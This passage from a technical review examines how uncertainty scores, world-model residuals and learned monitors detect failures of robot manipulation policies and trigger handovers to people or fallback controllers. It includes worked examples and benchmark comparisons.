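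The shared-encoder argument applies only partly to FoMo-FD. It uses the same frozen DINOv2 backbone as the policy, so both lose whatever DINOv2 discards. But FoMo-FD compresses the features with its own autoencoder, so it isn't affected by information lost in the policy's later layers. logpZO ran on the policy's visual tokens, so its weaker performance may reflect its features as well as its lack of context.

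The failures show where context matters. When the camera froze, the wrist-view detector caught nine of ten cases and logpZO caught one, because a frozen image looks familiar and is abnormal only in that it doesn't change. When the needle started in an unfamiliar position, FoMo-FD caught three of 20 failures from the fixed camera, while logpZO caught 19. As with the plate moved before the start, the unfamiliar position was already part of the history the model used for its forecast. Huang and colleagues give a similar explanation. The wrist-view detector caught all 20, perhaps because that camera moves with the tool and its image keeps changing.

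Across all tasks, the fixed camera caught only 46% of failures. The wrist camera caught 88% of natural failures and 99% of induced ones, while the fixed camera caught 20% and 57% respectively. The headline figure of 96% therefore depends on a favourable camera position and a test set in which most failures were induced.

### Reading a world model's internal state

*FARM* (Pei, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model without computing any residual. Its monitor reads the internal features of VLA-JEPA, a VLA trained together with a world model, just before the model outputs its prediction. The world model stays frozen, and a 33,985-parameter network trained on labelled rollouts maps these features to a failure score. FARM is therefore a probe like *SAFE*, but it uses predictive features instead of policy features. *Foresight* (2026) also trains a detector on world-model latents with success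 and failure labels, and needs no access to the policy's internals.

The simulated test used 500 rollouts of ten LIBERO tasks, seven of which supplied training data. Pei and colleagues cut all rollouts of a task to the same length so that a detector could not identify failures by their longer duration. The distance baselines used policy features and compared each latent with successful and failed examples, so they also had failure labels.

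| Detector (AUROC) | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| FARM | 0.837 | 0.657 |
| *SAFE* probe | 0.782 | 0.561 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.772 | 0.611 |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine) | 0.655 | 0.663 |
| RND | 0.668 | 0.580 |
| logpZO | 0.656 | 0.522 |
| Consistency of successive plans | 0.583 | 0.683 |

FARM performed best on familiar tasks, but on unseen ones it did worse than a simple comparison of successive plans, which needs no training. On a Franka arm controlled by a different policy, FARM's AUROC was 0.516 without labelled examples from that robot and 0.758 with them. World-model features contain information about failure, but the learned mapping from those features to failure predictions doesn't transfer reliably.

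It's also unclear how much the prediction contributes. In a separate test on the familiar tasks, the features entering the predictor gave an AUROC of 0.831, compared with 0.857 for those at its end, so most of the signal was present before the model made its prediction.

### When a residual adds information

A residual reacts to a change only if the change appears in the observed side of the comparison and the model fails to reproduce it. A powerful autoencoder with its own encoder can violate the second condition by reproducing the moved plate in its new position. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) challenges the common assumption that anomalies are harder to reconstruct. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) describes work by Bouman and Heskes in which autoencoders accurately reconstructed anomalies that lay between groups of normal data or beyond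 them. Improving a generative model may therefore make it less useful as a monitor if the score is based on reconstruction quality.

Even a powerful decoder avoids this problem if it receives only the policy's latent, because it cannot reconstruct what the latent lacks. What the latent lacks can include harmless details, such as a new tablecloth, which may trigger false alarms. None of the detectors tested above uses this arrangement, so its false-alarm rate on a real robot is still unknown.

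A score that predicts failures well may still add no new information. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that a latent could predict failures without improving a strong monitor that already used the vehicle's state and the model's outputs. Residuals can be tested the same way, by adding the residual score to an existing monitor and counting how many more failures the monitor catches.

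In Huang and colleagues' fixed-camera results, the world-model score FoMo-FD caught 46% of failures, and logpZO, computed on the policy's own features, caught 47%. Counting an alarm from either score caught 64%, without adding false alarms. The combination would have caught about 72% if their misses had been independent, and about 47% if they had missed the same failures. Their misses therefore overlapped more than they would by chance, but FoMo-FD still caught many failures that logpZO missed.

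## Uncertainty scores that decide when a person or a fallback controller takes over

Missed failures and false alarms have no consequences when researchers replay recordings, but they do once an alarm can hand control to a person or a second controller. In such systems, researchers can measure how often the task succeeds, how often the robot does damage and how much of a person's time the system uses.

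The threshold should depend on how long takeovers and failures take and how often the operator prevents a failure, but a conformal threshold uses none of this information. Suppose a takeover uses one minute of an operator's time, a failure takes ten minutes to clean up, and the operator rescues 80% of attempts that were about to fail. A takeover then saves eight minutes of cleanup on average if the robot would have failed, so it is worthwhile whenever the probability of failure is above 1/8.

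But the success rate of the whole system also depends on the fallback, so a good fallback can hide a poor score. If a policy fails in 40% of attempts, a score that catches 80% of the failures without false alarms, paired with a fallback that rescues half of them, raises success from 60% to 76%. Handing a random half of all attempts to a fallback that never fails raises it to 80%. To find out what the score contributes, researchers can compare it with random takeovers at the same rate, or with a fallback that is always on.

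### From SafeDAgger to Diff-DAgger

Researchers have long used takeovers to train policies. In DAgger (dataset aggregation), a robot runs a partly trained policy, an expert supplies the correct action for each state the robot reaches, and engineers retrain the policy on the enlarged dataset. The policy learns to recover from its own mistakes, but the expert has to label every state, and the robot may crash during training.

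Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, addressed both problems with SafeDAgger. They trained a classifier to predict whether the policy's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a fixed amount. When the classifier predicted that it would, the expert took over driving, and it labelled only those states. In their racing simulator, the expert was a hand-written controller with access to the car's true state. They report fewer queries than with DAgger, more laps without a crash and less damage. The classifier predicts errors rather than novelty, so it has to learn from examples labelled with the expert's actions.

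*DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) argues that a fixed limit on the distance between the policy's and the expert's actions is too strict when the robot is far from danger and too lax when it is close. Its rule uses dropout to sample several actions from the policy, and lets the policy act only if enough of them are near the expert's action. For a simulated running robot, at least 60% of the samples had to be within 0.3 of the expert's action. The expert and policy together then earned about as much reward as the expert alone, and the policy learned about as fast as under the other DAgger rules. Letting the expert act all the time was just as safe but taught the policy less.

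This rule would probably catch the moved plate. The dropout draws would scatter around 20 centimetres while the expert moved 35, so few draws would be close enough and the expert would take over. However, the rule detects the error by comparing the draws with the expert's action. Because it needs that action at every step, it can't replace a person's attention once the robot is in use, though it can make training safer.

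Later gates use signals available without the expert. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes *EnsembleDAgger* (2018) as a gate based on disagreement among policies, and *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) as one that combines novelty with risk and tries to limit the burden on the supervisor. Adding risk helps because a gate based on novelty alone would call the supervisor for a harmless new tablecloth, but not for a plug that jams in a familiar socket.

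Diff-DAgger (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2025) is a gate for diffusion policies. It calls the expert when the policy's training loss, which measures how badly the policy removes noise from actions, is too high. This loss needn't rise just because the policy has two good routes around an obstacle, which can make sampled actions differ. But the policy computes the loss from its own latent, so the shared-encoder argument still applies.

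### Takeovers that come too early or too late

Zhao and colleagues study when the expert should take over. If the expert takes over early, the recording includes a long stretch that the policy already performs well, but if the expert waits too long, it may miss the part the policy needs to learn. They also cite AutoIntervene, another 2026 method, for the argument that needlessly long interventions dilute the corrections.

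One monitor uses the features that a vision-language-action model (VLA) passes from its vision-language model to its action module. It fits PCA to the features from demonstrations, then scores each feature vector by the length of the part that lies outside the main directions. Like any PCA residual, the score doesn't change when features shift along those directions, however large the shift.

The program adjusts the threshold based on the expert's first few actions. If the expert begins by reversing the robot's last movement, the alarm probably came too late, so the program lowers the threshold. If the policy would have taken the same first few actions as the expert, the alarm probably came too early, so the program raises it. Each update multiplies the threshold by exp(−β) to lower it or exp(β) to raise it. With β = 0.1, a threshold of 10 would become 9.05 or 11.05.

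Zhao and colleagues trained policies on a narrow range of simulated scenes, then moved, rotated or replaced objects. Each method of collecting new data received the same number of expert actions. Across 11 tasks with π0.5, the retrained policy succeeded in an average of 70% of attempts with TimelyDAgger, 52% with Diff-DAgger and 46% with complete demonstrations. The retrained policy was tested without help from the expert, a program that could always finish the task.

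Takeovers triggered by a visible failure also gave 46%. Zhao and colleagues use this rule to imitate a human supervisor, but an attentive person might step in sooner.

Accurate detection did not guarantee useful takeovers. When X-VLA stacked cubes, TimelyDAgger's score separated failures from successes perfectly, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 1. But the policy retrained with score-triggered takeovers succeeded in 67% of attempts, compared with 76% when takeovers began only after a visible failure.

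In another experiment, which used no uncertainty score, the expert took over a drawer task at one of six fixed steps. Success after retraining was 42% when the expert took over immediately and 78% when the expert took over at step 80. Evaluations of failure detectors usually score early alarms higher, which makes sense for preventing damage but can waste expert time when the purpose is training.

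The monitor's detection results are very good, with an average area under the curve of 0.97 for π0.5, but the test may be easier than most. It mixed familiar scenes with altered ones in which the policy often failed, so a monitor could predict many of the failures just by recognising altered scenes. Even so, the VLA's features must have reflected many of the altered scenes at some point in the rollout.

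When a real robot had to plug in a cable, TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate with the target board in two new positions. This evidence is weaker because it comes from selected sequences of 30 consecutive trials per method.

### A safety filter with an uncertainty term

A second learned controller can serve as the fallback. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter that checks each action before the robot carries it out. A world model predicts the next latent, and a value function estimates whether later actions could still avoid a failure. If not, the filter substitutes an action from a fallback policy. Both the value function and the fallback policy learn from futures that the world model generates.

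Those predicted futures can be wrong. In a driving example, the training data had no images of the car entering one of the dangerous regions. When the model predicted a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped back to a safe place, so the next latent looked familiar even though the prediction was wrong.

Seo and colleagues respond by scoring the combination of latent and action. Several networks each predict the next latent as a Gaussian distribution. The score is the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions, so noise that all the networks predict does not add to the score. In a constructed example, two networks predict a single feature, and their means differ by 2. If both predict a standard deviation of 1, the score is 0.38 with the type of entropy that Seo and colleagues use. If both predict a standard deviation of 10, the score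 is only 0.005.

The method sets a conformal threshold on this score and treats any transition above it as a failure. The filter then learns to avoid uncertain futures several steps ahead instead of reacting when it reaches them.

The first test used a simulated car, with no failures in the training data. The filter recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. A filter based on a density score of the latent alone recognised 56% of unsafe states, and including the action raised this to 87%. Raising the first filter's threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it recognised from 95% to 43%.

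In the next test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table shows the results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Without an uncertainty term | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
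| Density of latent and action | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| Variance of ensemble predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Ensemble score with noise removed | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Adding the uncertainty term to the filter reduced the failure rate by ten percentage points but raised the success rate by only four, because most of the avoided failures became timeouts. The change is worthwhile if a toppled stack is more than about 0.7 times as bad as a timeout.

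The arm failed least often with the variance score, but the filter then replaced half the actions, and the arm succeeded less often than with no filter. Per 100 attempts, the variance score led to two fewer failures and 20 more timeouts than the score that removes noise. An engineer should prefer the variance score only if a failure is more than ten times as bad as a timeout.

This experiment does not isolate the quality of the score, because adding the uncertainty term also trains the fallback policy to prefer familiar actions. The improvement could come from better alarms, better replacement actions or both. Giving every score the same fallback policy would be one way to separate these effects.

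In the real-world test, the robot had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data contained 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements without contact. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse, this time with a filter. The tower fell less often when the filter included the uncertainty term.

The replay tests only for missed failures, because every recorded sequence had ended in a collapse. A filter that overrode every action might have done just as well. After the filter replaces an action, the remaining recorded actions may also no longer suit the tower's state. In a separate demonstration, a person controlling the arm could still tilt and extract blocks, which suggests that the filter doesn't block everything, but the demonstration doesn't provide a false-alarm rate.

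Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no visual distractions appear later. A plate moved before the robot starts falls outside these assumptions. The networks in the ensemble also share the world model's encoder, so they cannot respond to anything the encoder discards.

### Corrections that match the problem

A single score can't show why a robot is having difficulty, and the wrong correction may do harm. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TRIAGE* with a simulated arm that lifts a cube. They used the Mahalanobis distance of the raw sensor readings to detect sensor noise. To detect changes in the physics, such as a heavier cube, they used the error of five networks that predict how the readings will change.

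Each signal has its own correction. For noisy sensors, the simulator draws five fresh readings around the true state and averages them. For changed physics, the controller reduces the size of every action by 30%. The table shows success rates over 1,000 episodes per condition.

| Controller | Normal | Noisy sensors | Cube twice as heavy | Both problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 100.0% | 63.8% | 72.4% | 44.6% |
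| Averaged readings at every step | 97.4% | 89.2% | 64.8% | 57.3% |
| Smaller actions at every step | 88.6% | 58.4% | 78.3% | 50.2% |
| Both corrections if either signal is high | 96.8% | 80.6% | 70.1% | 59.4% |
| The matching correction for each signal | 99.6% | 94.2% | 84.2% | 80.4% |

With the heavy cube, the combined controller did 2.3 percentage points worse than no correction at all. That difference could be chance in a single test, but Kumar and colleagues also found that it did worse with a lighter load and with two changes in friction, where the loss reached 3.4 points. The problem came from the response to the alarm, since both controllers used the same two signals and thresholds.

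The rows in which a correction is always on provide a comparison that most takeover studies lack. With the heavy cube, constant damping achieved 78.3% and damping on demand achieved 84.2%, so detection added about six points. With noisy sensors, detection added five points.

However, the size of the harm probably depends on this particular correction. When sensors are accurate, drawing noisy readings around the true state and averaging them adds noise. Kumar and colleagues attribute the loss to resampling artefacts, so a different filter might do less damage in that case. A filter on a real robot would also have to work without the simulator's true state, so the gains with noisy sensors may be smaller there.

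The two signals were well separated in these tests. Sensor noise raised the first on 85.2% of steps and the second on 1.8%, while the heavy cube raised the first on 6.1% and the second on 12.4%. But the Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a reading is, whatever the cause, so a cube in an unfamiliar position could also raise it. Averaging the readings would not help the arm reach that cube. Kumar and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.048 as evidence of independence, but that figure comes from a separate experiment on tracking pedestrians.

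### Scores proposed as switches

Several groups have computed a latent distance on a working system and suggested using it to trigger takeovers, but they have not measured the effect of doing so.

In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (Moletta, Welle and colleagues, 2025), a person watched the robot and squeezed a trigger to take control. One task was to scoop as much rice as possible into a bowl in 45 seconds. A policy trained on 60 full demonstrations moved 41.0 grams on average. A policy trained on 20 full demonstrations and 40 takeovers moved 49.2 grams, even though its training data was 46% shorter. These results show that the operator chose useful moments to take over, but the uncertainty score had no part in the choice.

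The researchers computed the Mahalanobis distance afterwards, on latent vectors with 1,056 dimensions. In one trial, a weaker policy trained on only 20 demonstrations moved the spoon outside the bowl and got stuck, and the distance peaked at about 160. With an ordinary covariance matrix, the squared distance averages 1,056 over the training latents, so a typical distance is about 32. The two stronger policies began near 40. A threshold between 40 and 160 would have flagged the stuck robot. But the distance also peaked near the end of the trial for both stronger policies, probably because the robot stopped abruptly and shook its camera. An automatic switch would have to ignore such peaks.

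The two stronger policies had similar distance profiles, although their average amounts of rice differed by 8.2 grams. Moletta and colleagues conclude that the distance is better at revealing a stuck robot than at predicting performance. This is plausible, but their comparison is weak evidence for it. Each average comes from ten trials with large variation, and the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors if the trials are independent. Each policy also has its own encoder and covariance, so the distances may not be on the same scale.

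Saxena and Scheinker designed a complete switch for their simulated particle accelerator, in which a learned controller sets the strengths of 22 magnets. If the squared latent distance exceeds a threshold, control passes to extremum seeking, a method that makes small changes to the magnet settings, measures beam quality and adjusts accordingly. Extremum seeking needs no model of the accelerator, but it can be slow with so many magnets.

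As they moved one magnet by up to a metre, the beam became uneven and the distance rose from roughly 2–4 to 5–6. They give no threshold or rate of missed or false switches, and they leave testing the full system to future work. The separation may also be smaller than it looks. If the plotted values are squared distances and familiar latents follow the assumed standard Gaussian, a threshold of 5 would trigger the switch on about 17% of familiar beams, compared with almost none if the values are plain distances.

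The score uses a separate encoder, but the fallback is less independent because extremum seeking starts from the magnet settings that the learned controller recommends. Those settings may be poor in the conditions that trigger the switch. The autoencoder also trained only on beams from small changes around one expert-tuned setting, while the controller trained on several configurations. Some beams may therefore be unfamiliar to the autoencoder but easy for the controller, and switching in those cases would only slow things down.

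Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, built a tool that can show latent distance live while a humanoid robot restocks bags of crisps in a replica supermarket. The tool fits several Gaussian clusters to the training latents and reports the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest one. It also shows which joints are in unusual positions. However, the latents come from the part of the policy that encodes the robot's joints and hands, not its camera images, so a misplaced bag or shelf cannot affect the distance until the robot's posture becomes unusual.

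The paper describes the distance as a predictor of reliable behaviour but does not test its alarms against successes and failures. It uses the distance to investigate why the policy got worse after retraining on its own attempts. Success fell from 42% after the first round to 22% after the second, with 50 attempts each. By this measure, the retrained policies had drifted away from the human demonstrations, but their states were still well covered by the full training data. That data included the robot's own attempts, 75 of which had failed, so a score fitted to all of it can treat the states that lead to failure as familiar.

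## Failures that raise no alarm and the signals that catch them

An uncertainty score can trigger a handover to a person or a fallback controller only if it crosses its alarm threshold. In a silent failure, the score never crosses the threshold, so the policy stays in control until the attempt ends.

As on the real robots, the share of silent failures on LIBERO-Plus depended heavily on the policy. At thresholds set for a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, Seligmann and colleagues found that latent distance flagged all of X-VLA's failures but an average of about 30% of π0.5's, ranging from 20% to 44% across the four groups of tasks. Their comparison of successive plans flagged about 80% of π0.5's failures.

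The table lists seven conditions that can produce a silent failure. "Documented" means an experiment showed the condition having this effect. "Inferred" means the condition follows from the score's formula or is a likely explanation of a result.

| Condition | Evidence | What can catch the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder discards the deciding detail | Documented in image classifiers, inferred for robot policies | A score on raw sensor readings or on a separate encoder's features |
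| The change lies along a direction that varied widely in training | Partly documented for coloured ink in photographs, inferred for robots | A score that gives this direction more weight, such as a probe trained on failures |
| The reference data contain failures or vary too widely | Inferred | Reference data without failures, with separate statistics for each phase of the task |
| Averaging over time hides a brief error | Delays documented on robots, complete misses inferred | A score without smoothing |
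| The policy is wrong but steady | Documented on robots | A check of the task's progress or outcome |
| Ensemble members share a shortcut | Weak disagreement documented in simulation, the shortcut inferred | A model with different training data, or a check of the outcome |
| The threshold is too high | Documented on robots | More calibration rollouts and a test on recorded failures |

### Failures that look familiar

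Li and colleagues' classifier gave cats and dogs nearly the same features, which clearly shows an encoder discarding the detail needed to tell them apart. The same cause is harder to establish in a robot policy, because a low uncertainty score could mean either that the latent lacks the information or that the score is insensitive to it.

The Mahalanobis distance can stay low when latents shift along a direction that varied widely in training, as the ink experiments suggest. A robot's latents probably vary most with things that change during every rollout, such as the arm's position. If a failure shows up mainly as the arm being in a common position at the wrong time, the distance may hardly rise.

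Varied reference data can cause the same problem. Suppose the gripper's opening averages 8 centimetres while it approaches a bowl and 2 centimetres while it carries one, with a variance of 0.25 in each phase. If the phases are equally long, the pooled mean is 5 and the pooled variance is 9.25. The robot then drops the bowl while carrying it, and the gripper opens to 8 centimetres. The squared distance is (8 − 2)²/0.25 = 144 from the carrying phase but only (8 − 5)²/9.25 = 0.97 from the pooled data, which is about the average for familiar data.

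Separate statistics for each phase would catch the dropped bowl if the monitor can identify which phase the robot is in. They would not help if the reference data contained dropped bowls, which can happen when engineers retrain a policy on its own attempts, as with the supermarket robot.

### Brief errors and long averages

Seligmann and colleagues smooth their plan comparison over time, because a policy may also change its plan during a successful attempt. Each smoothed score is 0.9 times the previous score plus 0.1 times the current measurement. If the measurement jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed score is 0.10 after one replan, 0.41 after five and 0.65 after ten.

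With a threshold of 0.5, the alarm sounds at the seventh replan. A six-replan burst of inconsistent plans raises no alarm because the score peaks at 0.47, even though every measurement in the burst is twice the threshold.

Seligmann and colleagues show a real rollout in which smoothing delayed the alarm and latent distance, which they do not smooth, could warn earlier. They also found that stronger smoothing generally makes detection more accurate but later. Removing the smoothing therefore trades silent failures for false alarms, and pairing a smoothed score with an unsmoothed one may be better.

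### Steady mistakes and Sentinel

Agia applies his distinction between erratic behaviour and confident mistakes in Sentinel, a monitor that he and his colleagues introduced in 2024. It uses STAC to detect erratic failures and a vision-language model (VLM) to detect task-progression failures, in which the task does not advance as it should. The VLM answers questions about video of the attempt. Neither detector needs recordings of failures. Agia tested both kinds of failure on the same simulated box-closing task, so knowing the task is not enough to decide which detector a robot needs.

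A robot that ignores its instruction can move as smoothly as one that carries the bowl to the plate's old spot. If a robot told to pick up a pear reaches for a milk carton instead, the scene and the movement may resemble successful demonstrations with the carton. A latent from late in the policy may barely reflect the mismatch if the policy has learned to ignore the instruction.

Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their combined monitor can miss "failures that are consistent in features and actions". In one of their recorded examples, from a real robot, neither score rose in time. They suggest adding a VLM to judge whether the robot is following its instruction.

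Comparing the policy with a second model may not help either, because the second model can make the same mistake. Lee and Har's altered copies of π0.5 probably did so when objects had been moved.

The way a monitor combines a VLM with another score affects both how many failures it catches and how many false alarms it raises. Suppose a novelty score catches 80% of failures and flags 20% of successes, while a VLM catches 90% and flags 10%, and their errors are independent. If either can raise an alarm, together they catch 98% of failures and flag 28% of successes. If the VLM only reviews alarms from the novelty score, they catch 72% and flag 2%. The review reduces false alarms, but it can't catch failures that the novelty score missed.

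Sentinel runs two detectors, STAC and a VLM, in parallel so that the VLM can catch failures that STAC misses. In an independent comparison, *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) found that Sentinel still tended to classify failures as normal. Rolland et al. think it missed failures that were visible in the images but not in the robot's movements.

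STAC did little better than chance on their soldering task, with an AUROC of 0.536 at separating abnormal moments from normal ones. This may be partly because the policy used Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT). ACT usually predicts a single plan per observation, while STAC compares distributions of plans, so without varied samples STAC loses some of the information it was designed to use.

### A score based only on successive plans

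*Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler comparison that needs only one plan per step. Its score, TIDE, is the mean squared difference between the newest action chunk and the actions that earlier chunks planned for the same moments. The researchers tested it on a real two-armed robot in six tasks, including putting a hammer in a drawer and folding a towel. They used an ACT policy and a version that generates actions by flow matching, and set the thresholds using ten successful rollouts per task.

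| Score | ACT: failures caught | ACT: successes left alone | Flow matching: failures caught | Flow matching: successes left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIDE | 92% | 98% | 92% | 98% |
| RND on the policy's latent | 91% | 59% | 88% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 81% | 35% | 90% | 48% |
| Distance to the nearest cluster | 72% | 47% | 62% | 61% |

The latent scores' errors here were mostly false alarms, but in some tasks they also missed many failures. On the hammer task with the ACT policy, the Mahalanobis distance caught 33% of failures and the clustering score caught 17%. With the flow-matching policy on the same task, both scores caught every failure but also flagged more than half of the successes.

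The comparison probably favours TIDE, because Zheng and colleagues tested TIDE at different nominal false-alarm rates and then used 0.1%, where it did well, for every score instead of looking for the best rate for each. They set the rate per frame, not per rollout. A 20-second rollout at 30 frames per second has 600 frames, so a rate of 5% allows about 30 frames above the threshold in a typical success. TIDE's average balanced accuracy was therefore only 0.51 at 5%, but it rose to 0.95 at 0.1%, the lowest rate they tried.

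TIDE can still raise no alarm when the policy is consistently wrong. Suppose the plate has moved, but the arm approaches its old position in steps of 5 centimetres. The policy's current plan puts the arm 15, 10, 5 and 0 centimetres from that position over the next four steps. If the policy does not adjust to the plate's new position, the next plan contains the same four distances, and TIDE is zero.

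If the policy instead detects that the plate is now 15 centimetres further left, the new plan might be 15, 5, −5 and −15. The differences are 0, 5, 10 and 15, and TIDE is (0 + 25 + 100 + 225)/4 = 87.5. TIDE is therefore higher for the policy that corrects its plan than for the one that is about to drop the bowl on the table, which scores zero.

Zheng and colleagues' theoretical argument has the same limitation. They show that in familiar states TIDE stays below roughly L²ε², where ε is the change between successive observations and L measures how strongly the policy responds to such a change. They argue only that TIDE may exceed this bound in unfamiliar states. If a policy doesn't respond to the change that matters, its plans can remain consistent in those states too.

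Zheng and colleagues also describe policies that continue with "locally self-consistent actions while making no task progress", which is hard for a consistency score to detect. In the towel task, TIDE caught only half the failures of each policy. They attribute this to the variability of cloth, which makes plans less consistent even in successful attempts. They propose combining TIDE with other signals for cases where the policy's biases suppress it.

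When TIDE raises an alarm, the robot returns to a posture recorded near the last completed step and tries again. In tests where people deliberately disturbed the objects, this raised the ACT policy's average success rate from 18% to 77%. With an RND-based score instead of TIDE and the same recovery method, the rate was 68%. Most of the improvement therefore came from returning to the recorded posture, but a failure that raises no alarm would never trigger that return.

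### A probe that sees only actions

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also monitors only the planned actions, but trains its detector on labelled successes and failures. At each step, the detector receives the time elapsed, the overall size of the planned actions and a TIDE-like difference between plans. A small recurrent network turns the sequence of inputs into a probability of failure. The written task description sets the network's starting state.

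When a robot has stopped, TIDE is low because the robot's plans agree, but a detector trained on labelled failures could learn that very small actions in the middle of a task are a sign of failure. Neither method has direct access to the plate's position, so a smooth movement to the wrong place can still look normal to both.

The main test measured how well the score separated failures from successes during the first quarter of a rollout. On unseen tasks, ActProbe had an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.648 for a *SAFE* probe on the policy's hidden features. Three of the four unseen-task tests also included a simple comparison of successive plans, which needs no labelled failures. On those three tests, ActProbe averaged 0.738, the simple comparison 0.683 and the *SAFE* probe 0.638, so the simple comparison achieved nearly half of ActProbe's advantage over *SAFE*.

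Rollout length may have inflated these results too. If the test used the first quarter of each rollout, a failed attempt of 400 steps contributed 100 steps and a successful attempt of 200 steps contributed 50. ActProbe takes elapsed time as an input, so it could learn that steps 51 to 100 occur only in the failed attempt.

All three detectors transferred poorly from simulation to a real humanoid robot. Huang, Li and colleagues counted a trial as correct if the detector flagged a failure or raised no alarm during a success. ActProbe was correct in 11 of 24 trials, the *SAFE* probe in five and the plan comparison in one. The better of two trivial monitors, one that always raises an alarm and one that never does, would be correct in at least 12. The plan comparison's 23 errors suggest that its threshold from simulation was badly wrong for the new robot.

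### A separate visual detector

Rolland and colleagues' monitor, FIDeL, runs the camera images through a general-purpose vision model that is separate from the policy. It divides each image into patches and stores the mean and variance of every patch's features at each moment of the demonstrations. At run time, it matches the patches of the new image to stored patches and adds up the differences. If too many patches exceed their thresholds, a vision-language model compares the image with a similar moment from a demonstration and classifies the anomaly as harmless or not.

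Rolland and colleagues evaluated FIDeL's anomaly score on individual frames before adding the VLM. On BotFails, a collection of ten tasks performed by a robot under human control, FIDeL had an AUROC of 0.705. logpZO scored 0.652, and an autoencoder's reconstruction residual scored 0.499, no better than chance. On recordings of the ACT policy soldering, FIDeL scored 0.867, logpZO 0.826 and the autoencoder 0.811.

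These AUROCs measure anomaly detection, and many anomalies are harmless, such as a person walking past in the background. When the researchers counted harmless anomalies in the soldering task as normal, the share of normal frames without an alarm fell by 23 percentage points. Adding the VLM recovered part of this loss. The complete monitor caught 85.8% of failure frames and raised no alarm on 74.8% of normal frames.

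The VLM also dismissed a few real failures. It examines only images that the first stage has flagged, so it cannot catch failures that the first stage misses.

FIDeL might even miss the moved plate, although its encoder is independent of the policy. Suppose an image has four patches, one showing the plate and three showing bare table. Moving the plate only reorders the patches. The matching step can pair each patch with an identical stored patch at any position, so the total difference is zero. Real patch features also reflect position and surroundings, which would leave some difference, but the method gives little weight to where an object is.

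FIDeL has a similar weakness in how it handles time. It compares each image with every moment of the demonstrations and keeps the best match, which allows for robots that work faster or slower than the demonstrator. But a robot that stops halfway through a task keeps matching the same familiar moment. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss small misplacements and steps done in the wrong order. A separate encoder therefore solves only part of the problem, because the score must also preserve the position and timing of what the encoder recognises.

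### Predicting what an action will do

A monitor can more easily recognise a smooth movement towards the wrong place if it can predict where the movement will lead. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to recognise failures from camera images and a second network to predict how the next actions will change the detector's internal features. The detector evaluates both the current scene and the predicted one, and the monitor raises an alarm if either looks too risky. The detector builds on DINOv2 features, so the monitor does not depend on the policy's encoder.

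In the bowl example, the current image might look normal while the predicted image shows the bowl on the bare table. ReAP could then raise an alarm before the gripper opens, but only if the detector learned from the failures in its training data that a bowl on the table is a bad outcome. ReAP also has to predict the action's result accurately in the rearranged scene.

ReAP learns from successful and failed rollouts without requiring people to label when each failure began. Its target risk stays at 0 throughout a successful rollout and rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a failed one. If the robot makes its mistake at step 150 of 200, the target is already about 0.5 at step 100, when nothing has gone wrong yet. Training on these targets may teach the detector to treat some normal scenes as risky.

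Liu and colleagues summarise performance with balanced accuracy, detection time and a time-weighted accuracy that gives more credit to early alarms. A missed failure counts as a detection time of 1. From their definitions,

TNR = 2 × time-weighted accuracy − 1 + detection time,

and the true positive rate then follows from the balanced accuracy. The table shows the rates implied by their results on ten long LIBERO tasks. They averaged these results over five nominal false-alarm rates between 5% and 25%.

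| Monitor | OpenVLA: failures caught | OpenVLA: successes left alone | π0: failures caught | π0: successes left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | 81% | 73% | 78% | 96% |
| ReAP without prediction | 70% | 79% | 71% | 97% |
| FIPER | 69% | 93% | 85% | 88% |
| RND | 67% | 76% | 84% | 91% |
| logpZO | 30% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| *SAFE* recurrent probe | 16% | 89% | 90% | 84% |

Adding the prediction to the visual detector increased the share of failures caught by about 11 percentage points for OpenVLA and 7 for π0. For π0, this hardly affected false alarms.

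Even so, ReAP missed about 22% of π0's failures, more than FIPER, RND, logpZO or the *SAFE* probe. Its time-weighted accuracy was still the highest in the comparison because it had few false alarms and its alarms came relatively early. ReAP therefore suits an engineer who needs early, reliable alarms better than one who wants the fewest silent failures. The comparison also depends on the thresholds, since lowering ReAP's threshold would catch more failures but also raise more false alarms.

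### Information that latent scores leave unused

The shared-encoder argument also applies to TIDE and to the action features in ActProbe, because the policy computes its actions from its latents. So when comparing plans detects a failure that latent distance misses, the latents must have contained some sign of it. The distance may have given that sign too little weight or ignored the order of the latents. Pooling can also remove such signs. Zheng and colleagues averaged the encoder's output vectors before computing their latent scores, which could have erased differences that still affected the actions.

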